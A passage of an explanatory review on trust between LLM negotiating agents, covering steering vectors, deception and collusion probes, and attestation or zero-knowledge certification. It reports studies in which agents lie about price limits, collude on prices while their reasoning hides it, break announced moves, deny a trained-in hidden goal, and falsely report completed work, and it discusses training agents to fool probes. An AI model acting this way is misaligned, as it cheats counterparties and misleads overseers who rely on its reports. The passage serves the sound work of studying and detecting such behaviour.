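Scripted histories can't reveal problems of this kind, because the agent's moves don't affect what its opponent does next. For example, an agent steered to play tit for tat might defect by mistake in 5% of the rounds in which it should cooperate. When tested on cooperative histories, it will cooperate 95% of the time. But if it plays against a copy of itself, the first mistake starts a series of alternating retaliations, and the next mistake leads both agents to defect permanently, after about 30 rounds of play on average.

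*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* also argues that experiments on activations can miss the most important effects if they don't regenerate the rest of the game, because changing one action changes the history on which later decisions depend. Its method removes a direction from the agents' activations and lets play continue. This can show whether agents rely on something they represent internally, but it doesn't test whether adding a vector will keep them cooperating. Sun and Zhang, like Fan and colleagues, leave play between steered agents to future work.

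Until such experiments exist, an owner can at least test the steered agent on many complete deals. To show with 95% confidence that the agent defects less than 2% of the time, the owner would need to see it keep its word in about 150 test deals in a row. The result would apply only to deals like those tested, with the same vector, model and instructions, and only if the agent can't tell test deals from real ones.

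## Steering personality, emotion and negotiating style

The two agents in the bicycle sale have to agree on a price before they can promise anything. Negotiating a price is a harder test of a disposition than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two moves, one of them plainly cooperative. A negotiation runs over many messages, and each side has a private limit on what it will accept and can bluff about it.

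*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice. The buyer could get it elsewhere for $2 and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 splits the gain equally. But the seller does better if the buyer thinks the seller won't go below $1.90, and the buyer does better if the seller thinks the buyer won't go above $1.10. Economists proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's limit, no bargaining rules that people would willingly and honestly follow can guarantee, in general, that every worthwhile deal goes through.

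In a negotiation, "cooperative" can therefore mean offering a fair price, telling the truth about one's limit, conceding readily or just being polite. Some secrecy is also legitimate. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, prompts the buyer's agent to infer the seller's hidden characteristics from its offers and language, and never to reveal its own limit.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five unsteered models bargain against copies of themselves for up to six rounds. In some runs, only one side knew the other's limit. A separate model graded how truthfully the informed agent spoke about its own limit, on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 4 meant full openness. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

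Bluffing didn't help the informed agent, since the uninformed agent usually got the larger share. About two thirds of the time, the uninformed agent opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit, and the informed agent made concessions. Ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, so an agent that learns more about its counterpart won't necessarily get a better deal.

### Steering a buyer's style

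Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, changed a buyer's activations directly. They first looked for the best place to add a vector, using short prompts that the model completes with a single word. In one, a buyer asks for a lower price and the reply begins "That's definitely", followed by "possible" or "impossible". They ran the model on contrasting prompts and used attribution patching to estimate how much copying each component's activations from one run into the other would strengthen the preference for the desired word. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in activations by a gradient, which avoids a separate run for every component.

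From the model's 32 layers, they then chose the one with the highest total score, which was layer 2 for making counter-offers and layer 4 for politeness. They built each vector from at least 11 cooperative messages and 11 uncooperative ones. In one pair, the cooperative buyer asks to meet "somewhere around $70", while the uncooperative buyer refuses to go above $60. The vector could therefore capture courtesy, flexibility or just a higher offer.

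The steered buyer was Llama-3.1-8B, and an unsteered Mistral-7B played the seller. The two models continued real haggling from Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements. Chebrolu and colleagues compared this localized steering with an instruction to negotiate politely and skilfully, and with global steering, which adds the same vector at every layer. The results for a single steered message were as follows:

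| | No intervention | Prompt | Global steering | Localized steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses gratitude | 15% | 38% | 41% | 44% |
| Apologises | 8% | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| Makes indirect requests | 11% | 24% | 33% | 37% |
| Is direct | 48% | 30% | 22% | 19% |
| Reaches agreement | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Buyer's saving on the original final price | −0.31% | 0.40% | 0.33% | 0.52% |

Localized steering clearly changed the buyer's language but had a much weaker effect on deals. It produced more apologies and indirect requests than prompting did, but significantly outperformed global steering only on apologising and hedging. The buyer's price improved by about $1.25 on a $150 item compared with no intervention, but the improvement over prompting was not significant. When the buyer sent two messages, steering both messages raised indirect requests from 12% to 45% but did not significantly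 change agreements or prices.

This doesn't show that steering leaves deals unchanged. The study lists 5,155 dialogues for the single-message test, but its p-values match samples of about 270 per condition. If so, the test compares nine or ten deals with eleven. The researchers also recorded agreement rates between 41% and 78% while tuning the vector's strength on 100 other dialogues, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% in this test.

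Chebrolu and colleagues also conclude that the effects stayed within the steered agent. Their main evidence is that steering both of the buyer's messages changed its language no more than steering only the second. But both messages came from the buyer, so this comparison tests whether steering builds up over time, not whether it spreads to the seller. They acknowledge that the buyer may have been as polite as steering could make it. If the effects stay within one agent, an owner who steers their own agent can't count on making the other side more cooperative.

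### Steering how hard an agent competes

Steering had a much larger economic effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), although its agents set prices without bargaining. Two sellers, both using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, priced competing products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost them $1. They would charge $1.47 under full competition and $1.93 if they acted as a monopoly. When told to maximise profit, they charged an average of $1.67. A prompt that also told them to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90 but lowered their profits.

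The researchers built their steering vector from the consequences of the agents' decisions. They replayed the game from each round to find the 50 moments that most increased later collusion and the 50 that most reduced it, then contrasted the agents' activations during reasoning at the two sets of moments. Steering towards competition lowered the price to $1.49, while steering towards collusion gave the sellers 78% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The vector also worked with three sellers and at other price levels, though its effect was weaker when the researchers steered only some of the sellers.

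The agents' written reasoning did not reveal this. A model that read it put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% at every steering strength, and none of seven judge models tracked the change in behaviour. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector had changed what agents wrote, while their decisions moved in the opposite direction. The vector in the collusion experiment may have changed decisions instead because its examples were chosen by their consequences.

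Cooperation between the sellers hurts their customers. An owner could steer an agent to be "cooperative" in this sense and truthfully tell a buyer that it is cooperative, and the buyer would pay more.

### Agreeable agents and those that exploit them

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered the activations of Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion weights. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against simple programs. In some games, each side also announced "cooperate" or "defect" before moving. Steering towards agreeableness changed the median rates considerably:

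| Behaviour | Unsteered | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with an opponent that always defects | 0% | 44% |
| Cooperates when a random opponent returns to cooperation | 0% | 75% |
| Defects in response to a random opponent's defection | 100% | 25% |
| Breaks its announcement, altruistic opponent | 70% | 0% |
| Breaks its announcement, selfish opponent | 70% | 10% |

Under the standard payoffs, an opponent that always defects against the agreeable agent earns 0.44 × 5 + 0.56 × 1 = 2.76 per round, slightly less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. It can earn more than 3 by defecting occasionally. A single defection gains it 2, and if retaliation lasts one round, it then has a 25% chance of losing 3, for an average loss of 0.75. The unsteered agent retaliates every time, so its opponent would always lose 3 after defecting, a deterrent that steering removed along with the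 agent's hostility.

Conscientiousness had similar but mostly smaller effects. It reduced broken announcements to 10% against an altruistic opponent and 20% against a selfish one, but also made the agent easier to exploit. When Ong and colleagues had steered agents play each other, two agreeable agents together served 60% less prison time than two unsteered ones. But across all pairings, agreeable and conscientious agents consistently got the worst results for themselves. An owner therefore has good reason to steer an agent this way only if the other owner does too.

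Prompts can raise the same concern about exploitation without access to activations. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and colleagues prompted three GPT models, including GPT-5, with personality traits. Agreeableness led to cooperation in all three.

### Honesty when there is something to hide

The drop in broken announcements could reflect greater cooperation rather than greater honesty. An agent that always announces "cooperate" and always cooperates never breaks its word, even if it would lie whenever it wanted to defect. Telling the two apart would require steering for honesty in an agent that has something to hide, such as its limit in a price negotiation.

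There is little evidence on steering honesty or aggression in real bargaining. The evidence is clearer for training an agent to make a profit, which changes its weights rather than its activations at run time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to get better prices, without rewarding deception. Trained sellers became less honest by up to 0.72 points on the five-level scale, and trained buyers by 0.35. With one training method, sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

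One model closed fewer deals after being trained to play both roles. In one example, its messages were the same bland pleasantries as the untrained model's, but its offers went past what the other side could accept. Developers who sell negotiating agents will want to train them for profit, which could work against any honesty they add by steering. Nobody in these studies tested profit training and steering together.

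### Emotion as a setting

People's emotions affect how they bargain, so emotion might be another way to adjust an agent's behaviour. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) steered the activations of 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. The steering vectors for anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise were built from descriptions of real events that had provoked these emotions. The models then faced decisions based on seven games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game.

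The researchers measured how far each decision moved, as a share of the possible range, and how much of that movement was in the direction that studies of people predict. Qwen2.5-0.5B's decisions about whether to accept an offer in the Ultimatum Game shifted in the predicted direction by an average of 32% of the range. Gemma-3-4B's decisions moved by about 25% of the range across the games, but the movements in the predicted and opposite directions cancelled out.

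In the Escalation Game, where bidders keep raising their offers to avoid losing what they have already spent, several models moved in the opposite direction from people. These shifts were no more than about 1.5% of the range, so they are better evidence that the vectors lacked the expected effect than that they reversed it.

When the models reasoned before answering, random vectors changed the decisions of all 23 models slightly more than the emotion vectors did. The emotion vectors' only advantage was that they pushed decisions in the predicted direction somewhat more often, and this net shift averaged at most about 7% of the range for any model. An owner who shows only that a "calm" vector changed an agent's decisions has therefore shown very little, since almost any vector might do that.

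For 18 of the 23 models, steering moved decisions further when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Lin and colleagues suggest that a bias introduced early has more chances to build up as the reasoning gets longer. Agents that reason through a deal before closing it could therefore be more sensitive to an unsuitable steering vector.

Prompted emotions had a much clearer effect on deals. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) told buyers and sellers in the prompt which emotion to show, without changing the models' activations. Five models, all released by 2025, negotiated prices for 350 real products. Neutral buyers closed 15.3% of negotiations, happy buyers 28.9% and angry buyers 0.4%. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so agents that respected their limits could close at most 50%.

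Anger is also the closest these studies come to testing aggressive bargaining. Angry buyers' threat to walk away was believable, and sellers lowered their prices fastest for them, but these buyers rejected the deal 87% of the time and so rarely benefited. Fearful buyers got the largest average discount, 17.4% compared with 10.1% for happy buyers, but closed only 3.5% of their negotiations. A single sentence in a prompt can change an agent's results more than localized steering did in the Craigslist experiment, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

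### Warm and firm at once

An owner would ideally want an agent that treats the other side well without being easy to exploit. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose setting an agent's warmth (concern for the other side) separately from its dominance (firmness about one's own interests). They cite research in which agreeable people did worse when dividing a fixed sum, but not when the two sides could create more value together. Negotiation theorists have long recommended being both warm and firm, which people find hard to sustain. Vaccaro and Curhan argue that AI agents could sustain both, even against a hostile counterpart.

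They offer this as a research programme and report no experiments of their own. If it worked, an owner could make an agent courteous and open to compromise without also making it forgive every defection, as steering for agreeableness nearly did. But the same setting may have different effects in different negotiations. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the effect may depend on the model. A counterpart who knew that an agent's warmth was set to 70 would still need to know how that model behaves at that setting when it has a chance to cheat.

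## Reading whether an agent intends to keep its promise

A setting such as a warmth of 70 shows how an owner has adjusted an agent, but not what the agent is about to do. A probe might show that. Suppose the seller's agent writes that it will book a courier tonight. If its activations at that moment depend on whether it intends to book one, a probe could detect the difference, and the buyer's agent could use the reading to decide whether to send the money.

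### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a developer needs examples with known answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs in which one set of instructions tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases. They record the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) except the last five, because a sentence about the blue whale being the largest animal, for example, becomes true or false only near its end. Without those tokens, the probe can't simply learn to recognise false statements and has to rely on some trace of the instructions.

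The probe is usually a logistic regression. It adds a constant, b, to the weighted sum of the activations, w·h, and converts the resulting score, s, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). For example, if there were only two activations, h = (2, 1), and the probe had w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, or a 73% probability of dishonesty. Training adjusts w and b to give dishonest examples high probabilities and honest ones low probabilities. The developer then tests the probe on examples it has not seen, preferably from situations unlike those in training.

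Researchers usually summarise the test with the AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a liar, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Why a high AUROC can hide many misses

An agent that uses a probe has to pick one threshold, whereas the AUROC averages over all of them. If 2% of honest agents score above every defector and the other 98% score below every defector, the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only 1% of honest agents would have to lie within that top 2%, above every defector, so the probe would catch no defectors.

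Gao (2026) reports something close to this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which tested a probe for predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Thresholds set to give 10% false alarms on one batch of cases gave about 19% or 20% on the next.

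Low false alarm rates are also hard to establish. If 5% of honest agents score above some threshold, a random sample of 59 honest agents has just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of including none of them. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5% therefore needs at least 59 independent honest examples. For a rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 299. False alarms accumulate when a probe reads an agent repeatedly. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, ten readings will flag about 40% of honest agents at least once.

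### A perfect score on broken promises

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, applied a probe to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, played 30 rounds with the standard payoffs and could send each other one sentence per round. Noise reversed 10% of their moves, so a player couldn't be sure that a defection was deliberate. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff, benevolent agents were told to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead the opponent when that would raise their own payoff.

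The deceptive agents broke 84% of their cooperative signals, the neutral agents 1.1%, and the benevolent agents none. The researchers examined 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent had signalled cooperation but a defection was recorded. In some of these the agent had chosen to defect, and in others noise had reversed its choice to cooperate. A probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.65 for a classifier that read the agent's message and 0.76 for one that used the state of the game, such as recent moves and defection rates. Classifiers trained on the agents' private written reasoning did no better than guessing.

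This looks like the reading the buyer's agent needs, but the agent had intended to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that such an imbalance doesn't bias the AUC. It does limit what a counterpart can learn from the AUC. By Gao's calculation, establishing even a 10% false alarm rate takes 29 examples, so 25 are too few.

A bigger problem is that the probe reads the activations at the token where the agent declares its move. An agent that is writing "Defect" almost certainly represents that word in its activations, so a perfect score is not surprising, and anyone with access to the activations could have read the declared move instead. The agent writes its message afterwards, in response to a prompt that reminds it of the move it chose. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can detect a choice the agent has already made and later hides with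 a friendly message, but not that a probe can tell whether an agent making a promise will keep it.

The same study shows what a liar can gain when the others have no way to exclude it. In its Public Goods game, four agents share a supply of apples. Those that harvest split the available apples, while those that clean get nothing but stop the waste from destroying the supply. The researchers placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones:

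| | Deceptive agent, per round | Each benevolent agent, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 |

In the apple game, deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often once messages were possible, which left more apples for the deceptive agent. In the two-player game, a cooperator can respond to a defection by defecting against that partner, and the deceptive type died out in simulated populations with messages. Cleaning in the apple game benefits everyone, including the deceptive agent, so a probe that identified that agent would help the other three only if they could also keep it away from the apples.

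### Reading at the time of the promise

The two agents in the bicycle sale make their promises before the evening when they have to act, so it matters a great deal how early a probe can detect a betrayal.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested this with an agent under orders never to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. A second agent kept asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in. Raghav trained probes to answer four questions from the activations just before each of the agent's outputs, comparing outputs only with others from the same scenario and round:

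| Question | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this output reveal the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next output reveal it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will the agent reveal it in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will the agent ever reveal it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The last question is the closest to a promise, since an agent that promises to keep a secret is saying that it will never reveal it. On that question, the probe for Qwen3-32B was barely better than guessing. Even one output before the leak, both probes were much less accurate than at the leak.

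Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found an even sharper drop over a shorter interval. Llama-3.1-70B answered questions in scenarios that gave it a reason to mislead the user but no instruction to do so. A probe that read the activations during the reply separated deceptive replies from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.604 for a probe that read them at the last token before the reply. The difference between deceptive and honest replies seems to become readable mostly as the model writes them.

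A probe may find no sign that an agent will break its promise because the agent has not yet decided to break it. In the repeated games of Shi and colleagues, in the settings where agents broke their word most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would. But when GPT-5.2 broke its word in the Volunteer's Dilemma, it had written this in its plan only 4.5% of the time. In most of the other cases, its announcement matched its plan, and it changed its mind after hearing what the others announced. A written plan may not reflect everything the model computes, so there could be an earlier sign of the change elsewhere in the model. If there isn't, even a perfect probe would find nothing wrong at the time of the promise.

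A reading at the moment of action can still protect the buyer's agent if the agent can withhold payment after seeing the result. If the buyer has to commit first, only the early, inaccurate reading can help.

### Being told to cheat and deciding to cheat

In most experiments, researchers make agents dishonest by instructing them to be. This makes the labels easy to assign, but it is then unclear whether the probe detects dishonesty or the instruction to be dishonest.

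Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committees in which some members had secret instructions to collude. The best methods then detected collusion in a different task, a card game with hidden signals, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. These methods transferred only partly to settings in which agents began to collude without instructions.

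Mohsin and Rahman (2026) explain in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* why the high scores can mislead. In their experiment, committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. The evidence supports one option, but the colluders have a secret brief to push the other through. Mohsin and Rahman add a new group, the decliners, who receive the same brief plus a sentence saying they have decided not to go along with it.

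A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues didn't distinguish colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe with decliners among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But when they removed the brief and the private messages from the text and had the model process the agents' own public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had mostly been detecting the brief and the sentence that marked the decliners. More of the signal remained when they ran the same test with two other models and a second task, where AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of each drop may have occurred because the probe wasn't trained on this kind of text.

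The stronger probe also flagged 59% of the groups in which agents were told to collude but never did, compared with 90% of the groups in which they did collude.

In the bicycle sale, if the seller has secretly told its agent to take the money and send nothing, a probe that detects this instruction is very useful, because the buyer can't see the seller's prompt. But the probe would wrongly flag an agent that received the instruction and refused it. More seriously, it could miss an agent that decided on its own not to ship. The models that broke their announcements in Shi and colleagues' games had a goal of earning more but no instruction to lie.

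To test whether a probe can read the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the brief and told them that going along with it was their own choice. By strict definitions, 674 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't rely on the instruction, since every agent received it. It separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. On the original colluders and decliners, with the brief removed, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the stronger probe. The activations therefore contain some trace of the decision.

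The decision probe is still too weak to be a good alarm. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest groups, its best version caught 45% of attempts before the vote. Training on more agents who joined did not help. The worst false alarms were groups that had talked privately for honest reasons, which suggests that the probe partly detects private agreement rather than bad intent.

Mohsin and Rahman scored every probe before the vote because a reading taken after the choice can score very well without revealing any intention. After the vote, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option identifies successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990, but the same rule finds nothing before the vote. This reason for reading early also applies to the experiment with Gemma.

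In a final test, they put the goal into the model's weights. They trained copies of the model on the replies of either colluders or honest agents, then gave all the copies the same honest instructions. The copies trained on colluders' replies voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, and the others never did. The stronger probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, although no prompt mentioned collusion. So the probes detect more than instructions, though this one may have picked up some trace of the colluders' style rather than the goal.

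However, the thresholds carried over badly. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the stronger probe flagged every colluding group but also 21% to 28% of the honest ones. The decision probe flagged no honest groups and caught 14% of the colluding ones. An owner who certifies a probe on one kind of agent can't assume the probe will have the same error rates on another, even if it still ranks colluding groups above honest ones almost perfectly.

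### What a lie detector can say about a promise

The strongest recent results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task while working for a user. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's score after the answer "No" with its score after "Yes". On the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, slightly above the 97.7% of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. These agents were instructed to pursue the second task, but the probes' training data contained few examples of this kind.

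The probes detect what Hollinsworth and colleagues call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. The researchers deliberately do not try to detect an intention to deceive. "I will ship tonight" is a knowing falsehood if the agent already expects not to ship. If the agent means it but changes its mind an hour later, it has not lied, and even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged the statement. Asking the agent again just before it acts would catch some of these changes of mind.

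In another experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. It behaved normally with customers on the free tier. When business customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. The model gave free users the same denial when they asked, but the probe flagged only 2% of those responses. The researchers suggest that in its free-tier role, the model may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. An agent that cheats only certain customers could therefore pass an inspection by anyone else without lying.

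### Are the readings accurate enough?

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that misreport their own work. Nine models carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressures such as a corrupted file or a notice from management. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads when it had deleted none. The share of misleading reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

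The researchers tested a probe for false claims on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others, all by Gemini models. Its AUROC was 0.979. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs, or 7 of 37. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. Because outsiders can't access Gemini's activations, a smaller open-weight model reread the transcripts and the probe used that model's activations. The readings therefore can't reflect anything that Gemini left out of the transcript.

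These detection rates can be set against the formula for how accurate a reading must be to keep defectors out of a population. With the standard payoffs and a false alarm rate f, the miss rate has to be below (1 − f)(2 + f)/4. None of the probes was tested on promises in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so the comparison only illustrates the size of the errors:

| Probe | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Highest tolerable miss rate | Deters defectors? |
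|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to collude (Mohsin and Rahman) | 1% | 55% | 50% | No |
| False report (*AgentDecept*) | 1% | 81% | 50% | No |
| False report (*AgentDecept*) | 2% | 43% | 49% | Narrowly |
| False report (*AgentDecept*) | 5% | 0% | 49% | Yes |
| Denial of a trained-in goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 2% | 6% | 49% | Yes |

The probe's narrow pass is not secure. The probe caught 21 of 37 deceptive runs and would have failed if it had caught 18. Its false alarm rate is also measured per turn, while its miss rate is measured per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of honest runs. The highest tolerable miss rate would then be 41%, and the probe would fail with its miss rate of 43%. False alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, so the true share of honest runs flagged is probably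 between 2% and 28%.

With these payoffs, the formula allows a much higher rate of false alarms than of misses, so an owner should loosen the threshold for flagging, although honest agents would then lose deals. With a 5% false-alarm rate per turn over 16 independent turns, the probe would flag 56% of honest runs. It would still deter defectors, but two honest agents would both cooperate in only 19% of their deals, and their average payoff would be about 2.1 instead of 3.

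Probes have not yet been shown to be accurate enough for high stakes. When a cheat can take 100 from the victim, the miss rate has to be below 2% even without false alarms, and only the row with no misses meets that limit. Even that row doesn't show that the true miss rate is below 2%, because a probe that misses 8% of liars would still have about a 5% chance of catching 37 in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is low enough at a 5% false alarm rate, a developer would need to catch about 165 liars without missing one.

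Nobody had trained the agents in these experiments to fool a probe. A dishonest owner has good reason to do so, and such training can work. The buyer's agent also never sees the seller's activations, only a probe reading that the seller sends. A seller willing to break a promise would also be willing to fake that reading, so an accurate probe is of little use without proof that the reading is authentic.

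## Proving to the other side which model ran and how it was steered

A seller who could fake a probe reading could also disclose one steering vector and run the agent with another. The buyer in the bicycle sale therefore needs a certificate it can check without trusting the seller.

### What a certificate must cover

An owner can fix an item in advance by publishing a commitment to it. This is a short number, computed from the item and usually some random digits, that reveals nothing about the item but in practice fits no other. The owner can then keep a prompt secret but can't swap it for another one later. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes that companies selling access to secret models commit to their weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and sampling key. A steered agent with a probe needs a longer list:

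| Item | What a dishonest seller could do if the certificate omitted it |
|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Run a different model, or one trained to cheat |
| Prompt, including hidden instructions | Tell the agent to take the money and send nothing |
| Steering vector, layer and coefficient | Weaken the steering or reverse it |
| Tokens at which the steering applies | Switch it off for the message that matters |
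| Any other change to the activations | Add a second vector that makes the agent expect betrayal |
| Probe, the layer and token it reads, and threshold | Raise the threshold until the agent passes |
| Source of randomness | Pick the random draw that gives the most useful answer |
| The deal itself | Reuse a clean reading from an earlier deal |

The prompt matters even to a buyer who only cares about steering, because text can have the same effect as a vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a method for finding text that reproduces a vector's effect when added to the prompt. The match was almost perfect for a vector that makes a model answer in German. A seller might therefore be able to cancel a disclosed vector with a few words in a secret prompt.

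A proof can also easily leave out the deal it is meant to support. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary proof that a model had produced a certain output and changed the details that accompanied it, such as the request the output was supposed to answer. The proof stayed valid after all six kinds of substitution they tried, because nothing in it tied the computation to those details.

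### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which software it is running. For the seller's agent, it could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a program that loads the model, adds the steering vector, runs the probe and returns the agent's message with the score.
2. The seller starts this program in an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware computes a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
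3. The buyer sends a fresh random number along with its message. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that including this number in the signed statement stops anyone from replaying an old one.
4. The program runs the agent and hashes the input, the output and every item on the list above. The hardware signs these hashes together with the program's own.
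5. The buyer checks the signature, compares the program's hash with one it has computed from the published code, and checks that the other hashes match the messages and the seller's commitments.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system like this for guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's messages for harmful or false content. The system ran on Amazon's secure hardware and detected every simulated attack, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code and 100 changes to the agent's response. Running in the enclave made responses and checks 34% slower on average. Signing took about 100 milliseconds and verification took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only $0.19 an hour.

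A steered agent would probably cost more, because to attest a steering vector, the owner would have to run the model itself on secure hardware. For a large model, that means GPUs with this kind of protection. In this experiment, the language models ran outside the enclave. The protected program called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the signature covered what the program sent and received but not what happened inside GPT-5.1.

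The method can keep the weights, the vector and the prompt secret from the buyer, but the hardware's attestation doesn't automatically cover secret inputs. In Jin and colleagues' system, for example, the hash covers the guardrail but not the developer's private agent. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this by having the owner publish a commitment to a private prompt, which anyone can compare with the hash that the enclave signs. A hash taken at startup shows which code the machine loaded but not which part of that code wrote the output. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) therefore adds a monitor that lets only the requested operation write the result.

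The buyer has to trust the hardware manufacturer or the cloud company. Song points out that this includes trusting its signing keys, firmware and protection against side channels, which are physical traces, such as timing, that can leak secrets.

### Running the agent again

A verifier who has the model can instead replay the run from the recorded inputs and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) offers two ways to compare them. The verifier can check whether the claimed model would have produced the same tokens with the same random seed. Or both sides can multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which condenses thousands of numbers into a few, and compare these fingerprints. TOPLOC, a similar method that *VeriLLM* (2025) describes, stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens.

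The comparison has to tolerate small differences because models normally compute with rounded numbers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the results vary with the software, the order of additions and the number of requests processed at once. Leaving out a vector strong enough to change the agent's behaviour should usually produce a larger difference than that. But if a probe score is close to its threshold, two honest runs could fall on opposite sides of it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how much probe scores vary because of these rounding differences.

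Replay takes about as much compute as running the model once more. If the seller's agent uses an open-weight model, the buyer could replay the run before paying. But the buyer would also need the seller's prompt, which may well contain the lowest price the seller will accept. The seller could instead show the prompt to a neutral verifier, but then the buyer would have to trust the verifier.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

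A zero-knowledge proof could show the buyer that the run followed the committed settings without revealing the prompt or the weights. The buyer would have to trust only the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, not an auditor or a hardware manufacturer.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying activations by weights, and there is a cheap way to check such a multiplication. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and the weights form a table with rows (1, 3) and (4, 2). The result is (2 × 1 + 1 × 4, 2 × 3 + 1 × 2) = (6, 8). Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a random number z to merge the separate results into a single equation, which here is

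6 + 8z = 2(1 + 3z) + 1(4 + 2z).

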